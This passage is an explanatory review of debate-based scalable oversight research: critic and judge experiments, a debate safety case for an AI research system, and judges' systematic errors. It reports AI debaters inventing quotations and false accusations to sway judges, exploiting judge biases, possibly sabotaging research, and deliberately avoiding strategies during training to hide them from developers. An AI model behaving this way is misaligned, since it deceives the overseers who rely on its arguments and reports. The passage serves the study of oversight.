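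When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although the solver also learned to use capital letters and accusations. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the known answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic learned this only slowly, even though it could learn to recognise correct solutions for itself.

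The experiments gave conflicting results on whether developers need to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting stronger criticisms made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that using a critic that was not trained alongside the solver gave no better results than using no critic.

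One possible explanation is that selection can only choose among arguments a model already writes fairly often, while training can gradually produce behaviour that was almost absent at the start. A fixed critic may work against familiar tricks but fail against new ones. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments, so it may also have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

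Designing the rewards carefully may not prevent these problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with prover-estimator debate on long reading tasks. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Do these tasks require weighing evidence?

Most of the 2026 experiments used mathematics or programming, where an answer is right or wrong and a complete argument can prove it. A judge who accepts a bad solution has usually failed to follow a deduction. The judge never has to weigh one piece of inconclusive evidence against another. Elasky and colleagues warn that their results on programming and logic puzzles may not carry over to less clear-cut subjects, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect.

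The reading questions are closer to the warehouse case. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues reproduce, both debaters use real quotations that don't prove their conclusions. The question is why a family is travelling through space. One debater quotes a relative who plans to have many children and build a community, and concludes that the family are missionaries. The other quotes a grandfather who boasts about making a hundred million dollars, and concludes that the family want money.

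But the judge in these debates has help that the judge of the warehouse fire lacks. Software confirms each quotation, so the judge doesn't have to ask whether a witness is mistaken. Both debaters can also read the full story and quote the passage that settles the question, if there is one, while no such passage exists for the fire. A judge could do well on reading questions by trusting whichever debater has the more direct quotation, but that habit would help little in comparing the burns with the kerosene.

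*BoardgameQA* (2023) tests defeasible reasoning with artificial problems, each containing some facts, rules that may contradict each other, and a list of which rules take priority. A version about the fire might have one rule that a device near the deepest burns started the fire, and a second, higher-priority rule that a heater near a smell of kerosene started it. The answer would then be the heater.

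This tests whether a model can handle conflicting rules, but it supplies the priorities that someone judging a real fire would have to work out, so anyone who follows the instructions will reach the right answer. Debate researchers do not appear to have used it, although it would suit some experiments. For example, a debater might learn to win by leaving out the rule that overrides its own, and researchers could count how often the opponent supplied the missing rule.

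Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) think existing debate methods are seriously weak at combining uncertain evidence. They imagine ten research papers, each giving some reason to believe that a new AI system is not secretly working against its developers. The papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they could all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave. Debate splits a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, and the researchers argue that it has no satisfactory way to combine uncertain, overlapping evidence.

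Barnes and Christiano's conditional questions address part of this problem, because a debater who notices an overlap can ask how much the second paper adds to the first. They don't help if neither debater has noticed the shared theory. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, so checking pairs is not enough.

They suggest two kinds of test with known answers. The first uses questions that experts find easy and other people find hard, so that experts can mark the verdicts of non-expert judges. The second uses research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The evidence available at the start of such a project would support several predictions without proving any of them, and the people running the test would already know which one came true.

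### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of one based on debate, by Marie Buhl and colleagues. It concerns an AI system that carries out AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, the system works for perhaps twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The sketch rests on four claims:

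1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies available to them.
2. Debaters using those strategies give wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. The error rate stays this low after deployment, because training continues while the system is in use.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at this error rate.

The judge's standard matters most to the second claim. Nobody can check that claim directly, so Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, impossible to carry out in practice, in which human judges consider every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply. They argue that debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

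Work on obfuscated arguments supports the first step. The second depends on what the sketch calls good human input. Human judges may make random errors, which should average out during training, but their systematic errors must be small. Developers would use an AI model trained to imitate these judges, and it must not add many systematic errors.

Even a perfect debate method cannot correct errors in the standard it is meant to match. Suppose human judges always treat overlapping facts as independent, and so count the burns and the collapsed beam as two pieces of evidence. The ideal procedure, which would take too much work to carry out, would repeat this mistake wherever it arose, and so would a debate that matched it exactly.

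Buhl and colleagues expect that showing the human input is good will be one of the hardest parts of the case. Developers could run trial debates on mathematics and compare the verdicts with the correct answers, but people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how small the systematic error has to be. To make the problem easier, the sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

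They also doubt whether deductive arguments always lead judges to the truth. Like Barnes, they suspect that some truths can be known only through rules of thumb, so debate would fail to establish them. More seriously, a debater might defend a false claim by using a word in different senses in different branches of the argument. Each judge would see only one branch and find nothing wrong with it.

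Systematic error also affects the fourth claim. Suppose the system takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are harmful, and sabotaging the research would take 20 harmful actions in one run. If the errors are independent, a run will average two harmful actions and practically never reach 20. But if the errors occur together, the system could take 20 harmful actions in one run out of ten and none in the others, with the same 1% error rate. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming the worst about every error, and they limit the system to a setting where serious harm would take many bad actions.

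They do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. Besides the problem of human input, developers cannot reliably tell whether a model is deliberately avoiding some strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good objection, to keep people from learning about it.

### Reducing judges' systematic errors

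In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposed one way to tolerate systematic errors by human judges. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, may choose up to this fraction of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever questions Bob chooses.

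This rule disadvantages arguments that depend on a single act of weighing. Suppose Alice's case depends on whether the burns and the failed inspection together outweigh the smell of kerosene. That is one question among a vast number, so Bob can include it in his set and answer no. Alice would need several routes to her conclusion, each relying on a different kind of judgement. A reader of the post raised a similar worry about whether a computer program will ever stop running, because the answers relevant to any one program are a tiny share of the total.

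Irving also pointed out that the fraction depends on which questions people count. Human judges might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers can watch trained debaters to find out which questions they ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly.

Bob could also abuse the rule by deciding which answers to reject as the debate goes along. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate begins and let the copy decide. Developers can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy has to foresee a great deal, and Irving had not found a way to let it work out its choices gradually.

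Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply was that developers could sometimes compare ordinary judges with larger teams with more expertise and time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. This second method would set the margin for error near the largest value that keeps debate useful, and the judges' real error rate might be higher than that.

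UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes studying whether training improves when confident judges' answers count for more, or when judges pool their answers, discuss a question first, or have more time. Carro and colleagues have since tested some of these ideas, with modest results. The agenda also proposes experiments on how much small changes in a debate affect the verdict, and tests of prover-estimator debate with human participants.

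One systematic error comes from knowing that an AI system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people answers written by GPT-4 to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants could check the answers online, and half also received suggestions from the model about what to look up. The suggestions did not help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

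In a preliminary experiment, an older model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could talk to it answered 69% correctly. People who also read a short argument for each answer scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score. These arguments were much simpler than a full debate, but the experiment supports Demski's worry about judges who trust a system because it is nearly always right.

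The same team re-examined an earlier study in which people working with an AI model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, people tended to be right after shorter conversations, which suggests that many gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy scores well while people know things the model doesn't, but it turns into deference as models improve.

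Better measurements might show which of a judge's errors debaters will learn to exploit. *Can we trust the judge* proposes describing judges with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how strongly they lean towards one answer. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time. One accepts 60% of correct solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones, while the other accepts 25% of correct solutions and rejects 95% of wrong ones. The second judge distinguishes the solutions better but is too inclined to reject them, so developers could improve its verdicts by asking it for a confidence score and lowering the score a solution needs to pass. They would have to repeat the measurement during training, because the critics in Wells and colleagues' experiment made the judge more inclined to reject solutions as training went on.
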